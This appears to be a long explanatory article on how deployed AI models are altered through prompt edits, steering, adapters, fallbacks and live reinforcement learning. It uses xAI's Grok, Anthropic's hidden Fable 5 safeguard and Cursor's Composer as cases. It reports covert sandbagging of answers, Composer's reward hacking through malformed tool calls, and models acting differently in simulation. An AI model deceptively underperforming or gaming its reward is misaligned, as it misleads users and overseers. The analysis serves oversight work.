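xAI never called the July instructions about the media unauthorised. A review process can stop an employee from acting alone, but it can do little to stop the head of the company, who can ask for a change and expect the reviewers to approve it. A user who dislikes a slanted answer has no particular reason to care whether an employee or the head of the company was behind it.

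### Four kinds of permission

An employee who wants to change what a model says could edit the prompt, change the serving code, retrain the model or replace the weights in service. Each requires different access. The arrangements below are typical of large software companies, but each lab will have its own version.

| Action | Access needed | What normally stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a prompt | Permission to change a text file or a live setting | A colleague's review |
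| Ship serving code | Permission to merge code and deploy it | Review, automated tests, a build and a staged release |
| Start a training run | Chips, training data and a copy of the starting weights | A computing budget, and colleagues who can see the job |
| Replace production weights | Permission to store a checkpoint and to choose which one the servers load | Evaluations, launch approval and a staged rollout |

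Editing a prompt needs the least access. The usual safeguard is a rule in the code repository that blocks a change until a second person approves it. This works only if the live service has no other source for its prompt. If the servers read the prompt from a settings database that engineers can edit directly in emergencies, someone with that access can change Grok's instructions without touching the repository. xAI hasn't said whether its May edit, made at about 3:15 a.m., happened this way. To close the gap, a company has to enforce the approval rule where the servers load the prompt, make emergency edits expire quickly, and send an automatic alert when one is made.

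Requiring two people to approve each change would probably have stopped the February edit, since Babuschkin complained that the employee had asked nobody. It might not have helped in July. xAI doesn't claim that anyone bypassed review that time, and a reviewer looking at the changed lines might have seen only a harmless-looking call to an older function, with the offending sentences stored elsewhere. A better check is to build the model's complete input for a few hundred sample posts, before and after the change, and show the reviewer every difference in the text. The sentence "You are not afraid to offend people" would then have stood out, even if nobody could predict how it would affect Grok's replies.

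Large training runs are hard to hide because they occupy chips that other teams want. Fine-tuning runs are easier to hide because they need far less computing power. An employee can also influence an authorised run by changing the training data or a reward signal beforehand. Such a change may be only a few lines long. OpenAI's reward for the Nerdy personality was approved, yet its side effects took months to trace. A deliberate change of the same size could be just as hard to find, so labs have good reason to review data and reward settings as strictly as prompts.

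Replacing production weights sounds like the most heavily guarded action, and it usually involves the most checks. But somewhere in the serving system a setting names the checkpoint to load, and a person who can edit that setting can swap one model for another by changing a line. (They would need a suitable checkpoint to swap in, which most employees can't produce unnoticed.)

Signing the model file protects against this. The company computes a hash of the approved file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes. It then signs the hash with a private key that few people can use, and the servers load only files with a valid signature. If someone changed the two-weight model's weights from 2 and 1 to 1.63 and 1.37, the file's hash would no longer match the signed one. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models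 in April 2025.

A signature shows only that a file is the one the company approved. A model the company was wrong to approve, such as the flattering version of GPT-4o, would still pass the check. Signing the weights also doesn't protect the system prompt, although a company could sign that too and have its servers reject any other version.

Labs have published more about preventing theft of model weights than about preventing tampering. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists two-party authorisation for access to model weights, tighter change management, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The first two could help against tampering as well as theft, but the limit on outgoing data wouldn't stop an employee from replacing a file on the company's own systems. Customers can write prompts and sometimes fine-tune their own copies, but unlike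 some staff, they can't change the model that everyone else uses.

After the May incident, xAI promised extra checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. In July, by xAI's own account, the company noticed the bad replies in the morning, and the update stayed live until the afternoon. Monitoring may have shortened the incident, but Grok still posted bad replies for hours.

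### What a published prompt leaves out

xAI's third promise in May was to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and invite comments on every change. This has real advantages. A company that pushes its model towards its owner's politics has to do so in public, whether or not the edit had internal approval. Willison could quote the lines that xAI added about Musk and about Grok's identity because the company published them.

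But in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison reports that when he looked for the passage about offending people who are politically correct, it wasn't in the history published on GitHub. He notes that xAI updated the repository by hand. Anyone who checked it on 8 July to find out why Grok was praising Hitler would have missed a passage that xAI considered partly responsible.

Hand-copying is only one way this can happen. xAI publishes its prompts largely as Jinja templates, which contain fixed text, slots that software fills in for each request, and conditions that include or leave out a passage. For example, a published template could begin "You are Grok" and then have a slot called "style notes", which another program on the server fills with "Reply just like a human". The file on GitHub would be accurate, but readers still couldn't see the instruction. It isn't known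 whether the July text entered through a slot like this or bypassed the template entirely.

Willison recommended that xAI update the repository automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt. That would keep the published copies current, but it wouldn't show what text fills the template's slots. xAI could do both by publishing the assembled instructions for a set of standard test posts that contain nothing private, each time the code or the template changes. It could also let users see the full instructions behind their own answers. Even then, readers would have to trust that the company had shown them the same text it gave the model.

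Publishing a prompt also reveals nothing about the model's weights. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* noted in July 2025 that xAI disclosed little about its training data or alignment methods. Nothing in Grok 4's published prompt explained why the model searched for Musk's opinions.

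## Claude Fable 5 in June 2026: changing a model's answers while it runs

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had yet offered to the general public. In the accompanying system card, a 319-page safety report, Anthropic wrote that it might deliberately weaken the model's answers to people who asked for help developing the most advanced language models, and that it would not tell them when it did. Within two days, after widespread protest, Anthropic announced that it would replace this hidden safeguard with a visible one that passes such requests to an older model.

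The safeguard is hard to classify as a change to the weights or the code. One of the methods Anthropic named uses a small set of extra trained weights that software can switch on for a single request.

### What the system card said

Anthropic has since rewritten the passage. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay from the day after the release, reproduces the original in full, and its text matches the long excerpt that Willison (2026) copied the same day. The safeguard was to limit Claude's effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Anthropic's examples of restricted subjects were pipelines for pretraining (the long first stage of training), software that spreads training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of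 traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

The words "such as" make this a list of possible methods, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have said which it used. The current version of its *System Card* (2026) describes the original safeguard only as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", which would fit any of the three.

The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, left this safeguard out. It listed three others, one for cybersecurity, one for biology and chemistry, and one for distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Claude Opus 4.8 would answer in those areas instead of Fable 5, and Anthropic promised to tell users each time this happened. Anyone who read only the announcement would have thought Fable 5 had no hidden safeguards.

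Some reports confuse the hidden safeguard with the one against distillation. For example, WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible* (2026) says that suspected distillation requests "will now fall back visibly" to Opus 4.8, but they had done so since the launch. The distillation safeguard targets people who collect Claude's answers in bulk as training data, whatever the subject. The hidden safeguard depended on what a request was about, so a single question about splitting a training run across a thousand chips might have triggered it.

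### Changing the input or the activity inside the model

All of these safeguards need software that recognises restricted requests, and Anthropic uses classifiers for this. When a classifier flags a request, the serving code can treat it differently from the others.

The simplest method is prompt modification, in which software adds to or rewrites the text the model receives. For example, the software might add an instruction to explain general principles and leave out working code. In the two-weight model from the first section, this changes *h*, the number that stands for the input. The instruction is quick to write, but the model may not follow it closely, or may mention it in the answer.

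A steering vector changes the model's internal activity directly. The serving code takes the list of numbers at one layer, *h*, and adds a second list to it:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here *v* is the steering vector and α sets its strength. A common way to find *v* is to run the model on examples with and without some behaviour, average the activity at one layer for each group, and subtract one average from the other. To weaken help with training software, engineers might subtract the average for expert answers from the average for beginners' answers.

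In the two-weight model, *h* is a single number, so *v* can be 1. With α at −0.5, *h* falls from 1 to 0.5 and the probability of A falls from 0.73 to 0.62. With α at −2, *h* falls to −1 and the probability of A to 0.27. A prompt could have the same effect, but only if some text produces the right *h*. Steering can set the activity to values that no text would produce, which gives engineers finer control but also makes it easier to make the model produce nonsense.

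Steering can often be done by changing weights, although engineers usually treat it as a change in code because they can remove it by setting α to zero. Many layers compute *Wh* + *b*, where *W* is a matrix of weights and *b*, the bias, is a list of further weights. Adding α*v* to such a layer's output has the same effect as replacing *b* with *b* + α*v*. An engineer could save the new bias in a checkpoint and get the steered answers from software that has no steering code, without training anything.

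### Weights that software can switch on

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods train a small number of weights and leave the rest unchanged. The best-known method uses a low-rank adapter, and the two-weight model illustrates the basic idea. One training step towards B changed its weights from 2 and 1 to 1.63 and 1.37. The company could store the changes, −0.37 and +0.37, in a separate file instead of overwriting the weights. The serving code could then add them for one request, which gives A a probability of 0.57, and leave them out for the next, which returns A to 0.73.

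In a large model, a full set of changes would take up as much space as the weights themselves. A low-rank adapter saves space by building the changes to a weight matrix from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

(These letters are unrelated to the words A and B in the two-weight model.) Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, about 0.8 per cent as many as *W*. Training adjusts *A* and *B* by gradient descent and leaves *W* fixed. The adapter is smaller but more limited, because its output can depend on only 16 combinations of the 4,096 incoming numbers.

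The serving code doesn't have to build *W'*. It calculates *Wh* for every request, and for a flagged request it also calculates *B*(*Ah*) and adds the result. The adapter can therefore affect one person's answer without affecting another's, even if the same chips are processing both at the same moment. An engineer could also add *BA* to *W* once and save the sum as a new checkpoint, which would give the same answers as switching the adapter on, apart from rounding.

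An adapter therefore has something of both kinds of change. Its effects are as hard to predict as those of any other training, but they reach only the requests for which software switches the adapter on, and engineers can undo them at once. If OpenAI had trained its Nerdy personality as an adapter and loaded it only for people who chose Nerdy, the goblins could not have spread to everyone else through shared weights. (They could still have spread through old answers that OpenAI reused as training data.)

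After the protests, Anthropic adopted a fallback, in which the software sends the request to another model, Opus 4.8. This doesn't change Fable 5's weights or its calculation, because Opus 4.8 writes the answer using its own weights. The fallback is deliberate, unlike the routing fault that sent Anthropic's requests to the wrong place in 2025.

| Method | What the software changes for a flagged request | Weights that produce the answer | Training needed |
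|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt modification | The input text | Fable 5's | None |
| Steering vector | The activity inside the model | Fable 5's | Usually none |
| Low-rank adapter | The calculation in some layers | Fable 5's and the adapter's | Yes, for the adapter |
| Fallback | The model that receives the request | Opus 4.8's | None beyond Opus's own |

A fallback to another model can affect test results. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers with fewer restrictions to a small number of vetted organisations. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of practical programming tasks, Anthropic reports 88 per cent for Mythos 5 and 84.3 per cent for Fable 5. In 20.9 per cent of Fable's attempts, a safeguard stopped it and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Opus scored 82.7 per cent on its own, so weighting the Mythos and Opus scores by each model's share of attempts gives about 86.9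 per cent. Fable's score may be lower than this by chance, or because it is harder to take over a task halfway through.

Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind a model ID. It could have kept to the wording of that promise while using an adapter to change the answers to flagged requests. Customers could also reasonably have read its April statement that it never intentionally degrades its models as applying to weakened answers.

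### Why Anthropic hid the safeguard

Anthropic said it restricted this work because it feared speeding up other developers who might build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. It said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, but they do little to stop people who are willing to break them.

Anthropic later explained the secrecy in a statement on X, which Willison reproduces. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could aim an invisible one more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests that the classifier flags by mistake).

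If a notice appears whenever the classifier flags a request, someone trying to evade the classifier can keep rewording the request and see clearly whether each attempt worked. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the UK's AI Security Institute has published an automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers that works this way. Without a notice, the attacker has to judge whether the answers have become worse. If Fable 5 normally succeeded at a task 80 per cent of the time and the safeguard lowered this to 60 per cent, the attacker could learn almost nothing from one answer and would need around 50 attempts with each wording to be reasonably sure whether the safeguard was active.

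Readers of the essay disagreed about how long secrecy would have worked. One commenter expected China to learn the pattern in a few hours. Another replied that someone who has never seen the model's full ability in AI research has nothing to compare a weakened answer with. The essay asks why, if secrecy is so effective, Anthropic didn't use it against cyberattacks and biological weapons, which seem more urgent. Anthropic's statement suggests one possible reason: the company had been running classifiers for other kinds of misuse for some time and may have had less time to prepare one for AI development.

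### What researchers objected to

Many researchers objected mainly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote that he could not trust the best model in the world in his own field. He asked why Anthropic didn't use a classifier to downgrade such requests openly, as it later did. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* adds that researchers worried that they had paid for answers Anthropic had weakened.

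A hidden safeguard can also spoil an experiment. Suppose a researcher asks Fable 5 to program two training methods and then compares them. If the classifier flags only the second request, the second method gets worse code and performs worse in the comparison. The researcher then rejects a good method and may publish the result, with no reason to suspect the software.

Critics often called this sabotage, which goes further than the card. Anthropic wrote there that Claude would still respond helpfully, and it didn't mention inserting errors. But a user could not have told a less capable answer from a deliberately wrong one. Engineers may also find it hard to weaken a model in only one subject. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5. The launched version did not increase apparent distress, which Anthropic was tracking out of concern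 for the model's welfare. Anthropic doesn't say in the card how much worse that version made the answers.

The 0.03 per cent estimate was less reassuring than it seemed. If nearly all the affected traffic came from 0.1 per cent of organisations, and each sent an average number of requests, the safeguard would have affected about 30 per cent of their requests. The share would have been lower if they sent more than average. Suppose, as before, that Fable 5 fails 20 per cent of the time normally and 40 per cent when weakened. If the classifier flags 0.03 per cent of a user's requests, a failed answer has about a 1 in 1,700 chance of coming from the weakened model. At an organisation where it flags 30 per cent of requests, the chance is 46 per cent. Researchers didn't know which group they were in. The essay's author, who works on AI safety, asked many friends in the field, and almost none could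 tell whether their research would trigger the safeguard.

The author also argues that hidden false positives never get fixed, because users can't report errors they can't see. This is mostly right, but Anthropic could also look for false positives itself, and it keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days partly for that purpose. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the model because of this retention rule.

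Other critics objected to the restriction itself, so making it visible did not satisfy them. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who complained that Anthropic was allowing itself to use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. They disagree with Anthropic about whether the world is safer when one company keeps its lead. Anthropic's safety argument also favours its business, and we can't tell from the policy which mattered more to the company.

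### What the visible version costs

Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It could reverse the policy quickly because it did not need to retrain Fable 5. According to the revised card, dated 11 June, the newest Opus model now answers flagged requests in Claude's apps, and users see a notice that it has done so. In the main programming interface, the software blocks flagged requests by default and returns a reason instead of an answer, but developers can arrange for another model to take over.

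Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. In the revised card, it no longer gives the 0.03 per cent estimate and says only that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI research. One reader of the essay had already been switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. He said the model's work was so good that he would not have spotted the switch without the notice. The classifier had probably made a mistake, but because of the notice he knew about it and could report it.

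A fallback can also make an answer less safe in other respects. The next version, Fable 5.1, still has blocks for AI research and development, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September. Anthropic ran its standard behaviour tests on the whole system, with the classifiers on and Opus 5 taking over the requests those blocks caught. The overall result was slightly worse than without fallback, because the conversation sometimes continued with a model that behaved less well. Testing Fable 5.1's weights alone would have missed this effect. Anthropic points out that the replacement is also less capable of helping someone do harm.

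### A promise about the whole system

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the case exposed a gap in how AI companies describe their models. Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, says that Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it is not, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". Anthropic could train the weights to meet that standard and then use software to make the deployed model break it.

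Forethought warns that a company could use the same methods to make a model less honest on sensitive questions or more favourable to one government, and could limit the change to a single political party or person. Such a change would be much harder to discover than a new training target. Fable 5's safeguard became known only because Anthropic disclosed it, though inconspicuously, in the system card and people read that far.

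Forethought proposes that companies write "system specs" that cover both the model and its software. Companies could also pledge not to alter answers with undisclosed changes that apply only under certain conditions. An employee who discovered a breach would then have clear grounds to report it.

Read literally, the pledge would cover much ordinary software. For example, a harness that adds a saved note about the user's programming language also changes answers under certain conditions, and few companies list every such rule. A narrower pledge could forbid hidden changes that are meant to make answers worse. It would have ruled out Fable 5's original safeguard but still allowed the saved note.

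## Cursor's Composer: retraining on user feedback every few hours

A chatbot's weights don't change as a user talks to it, though many people assume that it learns from them this way. If a programmer mentions that her team indents its code with tabs, the chatbot will probably use tabs for the rest of the conversation because her sentence is still in its input. In a new conversation, it may well go back to spaces.

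A memory feature can prevent this by adding a saved note about the tabs to later conversations, again without changing the weights. If she deletes the note, its effect ends.

The company may also keep the conversation and use it, along with millions of others, to train a later model. This is learning in a stronger sense, but the changes usually take months to reach users, affect all of them, and are unlikely to include anything as specific as one team's indentation style. Deleting the conversation after training doesn't undo its effect on the model's weights.

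Whether a company may train on a conversation depends on the product and the user's settings. Under their late 2025 policies, OpenAI could train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out, and Anthropic asked consumer users to choose whether to allow it. Neither company trained on business customers' data by default.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has cut the delay between a user's reaction and new weights from months to about five hours.

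### Turning a keystroke into a reward

Cursor first used this method for Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept it or keeps typing. In September 2025 Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day.

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the method with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the average reward for showing it is

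$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

The reward is positive only when *p* is above 25 per cent, so training teaches the model not to make a suggestion when the user would probably reject it. The retrained Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would show 790 and users would accept about 303. They would reject about 487 suggestions instead of 700.

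GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had handled the same problem in its code. In 2022 a programmer who examined Copilot found a small separate model that scored each situation from 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion. If the score was below 15 per cent, Copilot showed nothing. GitHub's engineers could make it show fewer suggestions by raising the threshold to 25 per cent. Tab's threshold is learned in training and stored in the model's weights, so to adjust it Cursor has to change the reward and train the model again. Cursor chose this method because the Tab model had already learned far more about the code on the screen than 11 facts could capture.

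### From one Composer to the next

Composer is Cursor's programming agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits whole programs. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor retrains it from live use. (RL is short for reinforcement learning.)

1. Programmers work with the current checkpoint, which produces billions of tokens, and the editor records how they react.
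2. Cursor's software turns those reactions into rewards.
3. Training uses the rewards to adjust all the weights.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through automated tests.
5. If the tests show no significant loss of quality, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

Cursor still does most of Composer's training in simulation, where the model works on prepared tasks in a copy of the editor. The simulation is weakest at imitating the user, because a programmer is much harder to imitate than a programmer's computer. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says models can also sometimes tell a simulation from the real thing and behave differently in it. He was speaking in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview with him and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies much of the computing infrastructure.

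Live training has its own drawbacks. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and engineers can compare the attempts. With a real programmer, it gets only one attempt, and a bad one wastes the programmer's time. Cassano also pointed out that nobody uses a bad model, so a bad model gets no feedback. Live training can therefore improve a good model but can't create one from scratch.

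Deploying new weights is quick. Composer 2's weights take up about a terabyte, but a single training step changes only some of them enough to alter their stored values. Fireworks sends only the differences, which can be 20 times smaller than the full file, and pauses a server for perhaps 30 seconds to load them.

### Why the feedback has to be fresh

Cursor tries to train each checkpoint on reactions to that same checkpoint, which researchers call on-policy data. An invented example shows why. Composer can respond to a certain kind of bug by rewriting the function or by changing one line, and the current checkpoint does each half the time. Users' reactions are worth 0.6 on average for a rewrite and 0.8 for a one-line change, so training should favour the one-line change.

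In the method Jain describes, a positive reward pushes the model towards giving the same answer again, and a negative reward pushes it away from that answer. Both rewards in this example are positive, and each answer's push is its reward × (1 − its current probability). With 100 fresh sessions, the rewrites contribute 50 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 15 and the one-line changes contribute 50 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20, so the model shifts towards one-line changes, which have the higher reward.

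Now suppose the 100 sessions come from an older checkpoint that chose a rewrite 90 per cent of the time. The rewrites contribute 90 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 27 and the one-line changes 10 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4. Training then pushes the model towards rewrites, which users like less, because the older checkpoint chose them more often.

Engineers can correct for this by giving more weight to answers the old model rarely gave. Here each one-line change would have to count nine times as much as a rewrite, so a few odd reactions could swing the result. Jackson and colleagues write that the signal is noisy even with fresh data and needs large batches. With old data, training could also more easily push a habit past the point where it helps.

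### The results Cursor reported

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests on people who used its Auto setting, which chooses a model for them.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits remain in the program | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but Cursor reported the figures itself and published no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. If the changes are relative and users had previously sent a dissatisfied message in 10 per cent of sessions, the new rate would be about 9.7 per cent, or 3 fewer such sessions in every 1,000. That difference matters at Cursor's scale, though an individual programmer would not notice it.

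The first two measures are also probably close to what the training rewarded. In the interview, Cassano said that Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about an answer, but he declined to describe the rewards in more detail. As with the thumbs-up data in ChatGPT, users' approval is a weak test of a model trained to win it. The drop in latency is more convincing because it doesn't depend on users' approval.

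### Two habits that came from the reward code

Composer sometimes writes a malformed tool call that the software can't carry out. Cursor originally discarded examples with these calls before training, so they could never receive a bad score. As a result, Composer began to produce malformed calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Learning this trick takes no cunning, though Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" how to do it. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and Composer fails at a certain hard task 80 per cent of the time. A proper attempt then scores −0.6 on average, so training makes proper attempts less likely on tasks of that kind. Because the probabilities of all the model's possible actions add up to 1, other actions must become more likely. These can include broken calls, which training never penalised. On easy tasks proper attempts score well, so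 the problem doesn't arise.

Cursor solved the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures.

Composer's other, subtler habit was asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. It learned this because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Suppose an edit scores 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user undoes it, while a question scores 0. An edit with a 40 per cent chance of being kept then scores −0.2 on average, so training favours the question.

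Nearly the same reward calculation made Tab better. But a Tab user who gets no suggestion can keep typing, while someone who asks an agent to repair a program and gets only questions still has a broken program. Cursor wanted Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but because of a quirk in the reward function, which Jackson and colleagues don't describe, the incentive to ask never reversed. They write that the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply without a correction. They noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

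In both cases, training turned a fault in ordinary software into a habit in the model's weights. Anthropic's token-selection fault of 2025 was different, because restoring the old code restored normal answers at once. If Cursor's engineers had corrected the data filter and then stopped training, Composer would have kept making broken calls. To fix the behaviour for users, they had to replace the weights, either by training further or by returning to an older checkpoint without the habit.

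A reviewer could easily approve the line of code that discards invalid calls. A more useful review would list every way a task can end, including a broken call, a question and no answer, and work out the reward for each.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such exploits more likely but also easier to catch, because real programmers complain when a model cheats, whereas a simulation gives it a higher score. This is true of faults that annoy people, but users liked the flattering GPT-4o, at least at first, and live training would have strengthened its flattery every five hours. Composer also usually receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If a programmer keeps an edit that contains a security hole and discovers the hole months later, the model will already have been rewarded for the edit.

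Simulated training also produces odd habits. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Composer 2 began during training to write long passages of reasoning in code comments, and it sometimes used no tool except the terminal. The researchers added rewards to discourage such habits as they appeared.

### What five hours leaves time for

Cursor has five hours to collect the data, train and test each checkpoint. That rules out most of the slower checks that OpenAI described for GPT-4o, such as having experts talk with a candidate model for hours, or running an A/B test long enough to detect a small effect before launch. Cursor has to rely mainly on automated tests.

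One of these is CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions because it found that public tests predicted real usefulness poorly. The tasks are realistic, with short, often vague descriptions and a typical solution that changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public tests. But a company's own test can favour its own model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on several independent tests, yet beat both on CursorBench when all three ran at their default settings.

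Frequent releases can also let small losses add up unnoticed, a problem that slower releases mostly avoid. At five hours a cycle, Cursor could release 144 checkpoints in a 30-day month. Suppose each is worse than the last by 0.1 points on some test. If the test has 500 questions, chance alone moves the score by about 1.8 points, so every checkpoint would pass a comparison with its predecessor. After a month the model would have lost about 14 points. Engineers can catch this by also comparing each checkpoint with a fixed one from weeks earlier. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether Cursor does this, although its monitoring of the editing rate did catch one slow trend.

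Frequent retraining lets Cursor repair some faults quickly. If one checkpoint is clearly bad, engineers can restore the previous one and lose only a few hours of training, whereas OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o also removed the rest of a large update. A slow drift in behaviour is harder to reverse because there is no single bad checkpoint to remove.

### Who decides what Composer becomes

Users shape Composer collectively, so each one has almost no influence. If a cycle draws on 100,000 sessions, a programmer who contributes ten accounts for 0.01% of them. People who use Composer all day have more influence than people who open it once a week. Everyone gets the same weights, so if most users find questions irritating, Composer will ask fewer of them, even when working with a team that likes being asked. The team can still add its own instruction. Cursor has said it is exploring versions trained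 for particular organisations, which would give such a team more influence.

Cursor decides how to score users' reactions. A programmer might delete an edit because it was wrong or because her manager cancelled the feature, and Cursor's software has to score the deletion either way. The people who design the rewards therefore have more power over the model's behaviour than any group of users. In the Tab example, if Cursor changed the two rewards from 0.75 and −0.25 to 0.5 and −0.5, the model would learn to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance was above 50 per cent. Tab would make far fewer suggestions, even if users' preferences stayed the same.

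Cursor also decides which habits to train into the weights instead of describing in the prompt. Cassano said some tools are hard to describe briefly in a prompt, so Cursor trains the model to use them well. He thinks Composer would behave as intended even without its system prompt. If so, deleting a line from that prompt may change very little, because the model has already learned the behaviour it describes.

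Cursor built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same checkpoint of Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion weights that anyone can download. Kimi's developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, had no part in designing Cursor's rewards. Cursor didn't mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2, and admitted the connection only after outsiders had identified the model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Moonshot publicly congratulated Cursor and said that the use was authorised, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

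Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computing power spent on the final model went into the base, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). That share doesn't measure how much of Composer's behaviour comes from the base, Moonshot's Kimi. Cursor's later training concentrated on programming, so the model's responses to anything else, such as a question about politics in a code comment, may owe much more than a quarter to Kimi. Comparing the two models' answers to the same questions would give some idea of how much. Composer 1.5, the version in the A/B tests, came earlier, and the technical report doesn't name its base.

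### After SpaceX bought Cursor

SpaceX, which also owns xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). The company that makes Grok therefore now controls Composer's rewards as well. It renamed the Cursor editor Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

It is unclear whether the five-hour cycle is still running. In the spring, shortly after Composer 2 launched, Cassano described the cycle as current practice and said his team was trying to shorten it. He expected to lengthen it again later, because user feedback arrives later when agents work alone for hours. In November, Cursor's *Available models* still listed Composer 2.5, with Grok 4.7 as the flagship, but had no information on how often either model received new weights.

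Data from Cursor's users also goes into larger models, though more slowly. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes training the model on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including programmers' interactions with agents. Grok 4.5 is meant for law and finance as well as software, so the way programmers react to an agent may now slightly affect how a model drafts a contract. The training data also accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's own code, which gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor doesn't know how large the advantage was, and said it had removed the data for future models.

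Recommendation and advertising systems have learned from clicks in this way for years, but the practice is newer for language models. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, published in October 2025 by RLinf, a project that develops reinforcement-learning software, called Tab the first successful use of the method in a live service. The claim is hard to check because a company can retrain on its users' reactions without announcing it. Jain wrote at the time that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to rate answers, and released a new model every few months. Cassano thinks any company with a busy AI product should use it to train its own models. If others follow, more people will use models whose weights change from one working day to the next.

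## Fine-tuning by customers and other outsiders

Cursor can change Composer for all its users because it controls the weights it serves. People outside an AI company can retrain a model too, but only people who use their version get the new weights.

Suppose an insurer wants a chatbot to write claims letters in its house style. It uploads a few thousand sample requests and letters to a fine-tuning service. The provider trains a variant of its model on them, and the insurer's software accesses that variant under a private name. The insurer never receives the weights, and the provider can screen the examples, test the variant or refuse to run it.

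The insurer could instead download an open model, whose maker has published the weights, and train it on its own machines. Cursor did this on a much larger scale when it built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5. The insurer doesn't have to show the maker its examples or ask before each training run. The maker can later take down the file, but it can't recall copies on other people's computers.

### Prompting or fine-tuning

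Most customers should probably start with a system prompt. The insurer can write that every letter must open with the claim number and never promise a payment date, then change a sentence and see the effect within a minute. Fine-tuning works better for things that are easier to show than to describe, such as the tone of 3,000 letters. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the resulting model "more reliably produces your desired style and content". Requests can also be shorter because the model no longer needs the style guide in its input.

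A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the model may still refuse an instruction that conflicts with its safety training. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and can change the model's disposition to refuse.

| | System prompt | Fine-tuning service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer changes | The input text | A private variant's weights | The weights of its own copy |
| Who holds the weights | The provider | The provider | The customer |
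| Who can screen the change | The provider | The provider | Only the customer |
| How to undo it | Delete the text | Call the original model | Load the original file |
| How long it can last | While the text is in the input | Until the provider retires the base model | As long as someone keeps a copy |

The insurer can read its prompt but not the fine-tuned weights, so it may not know what else the model learned from the letters.

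### What happened when researchers trained on insecure code

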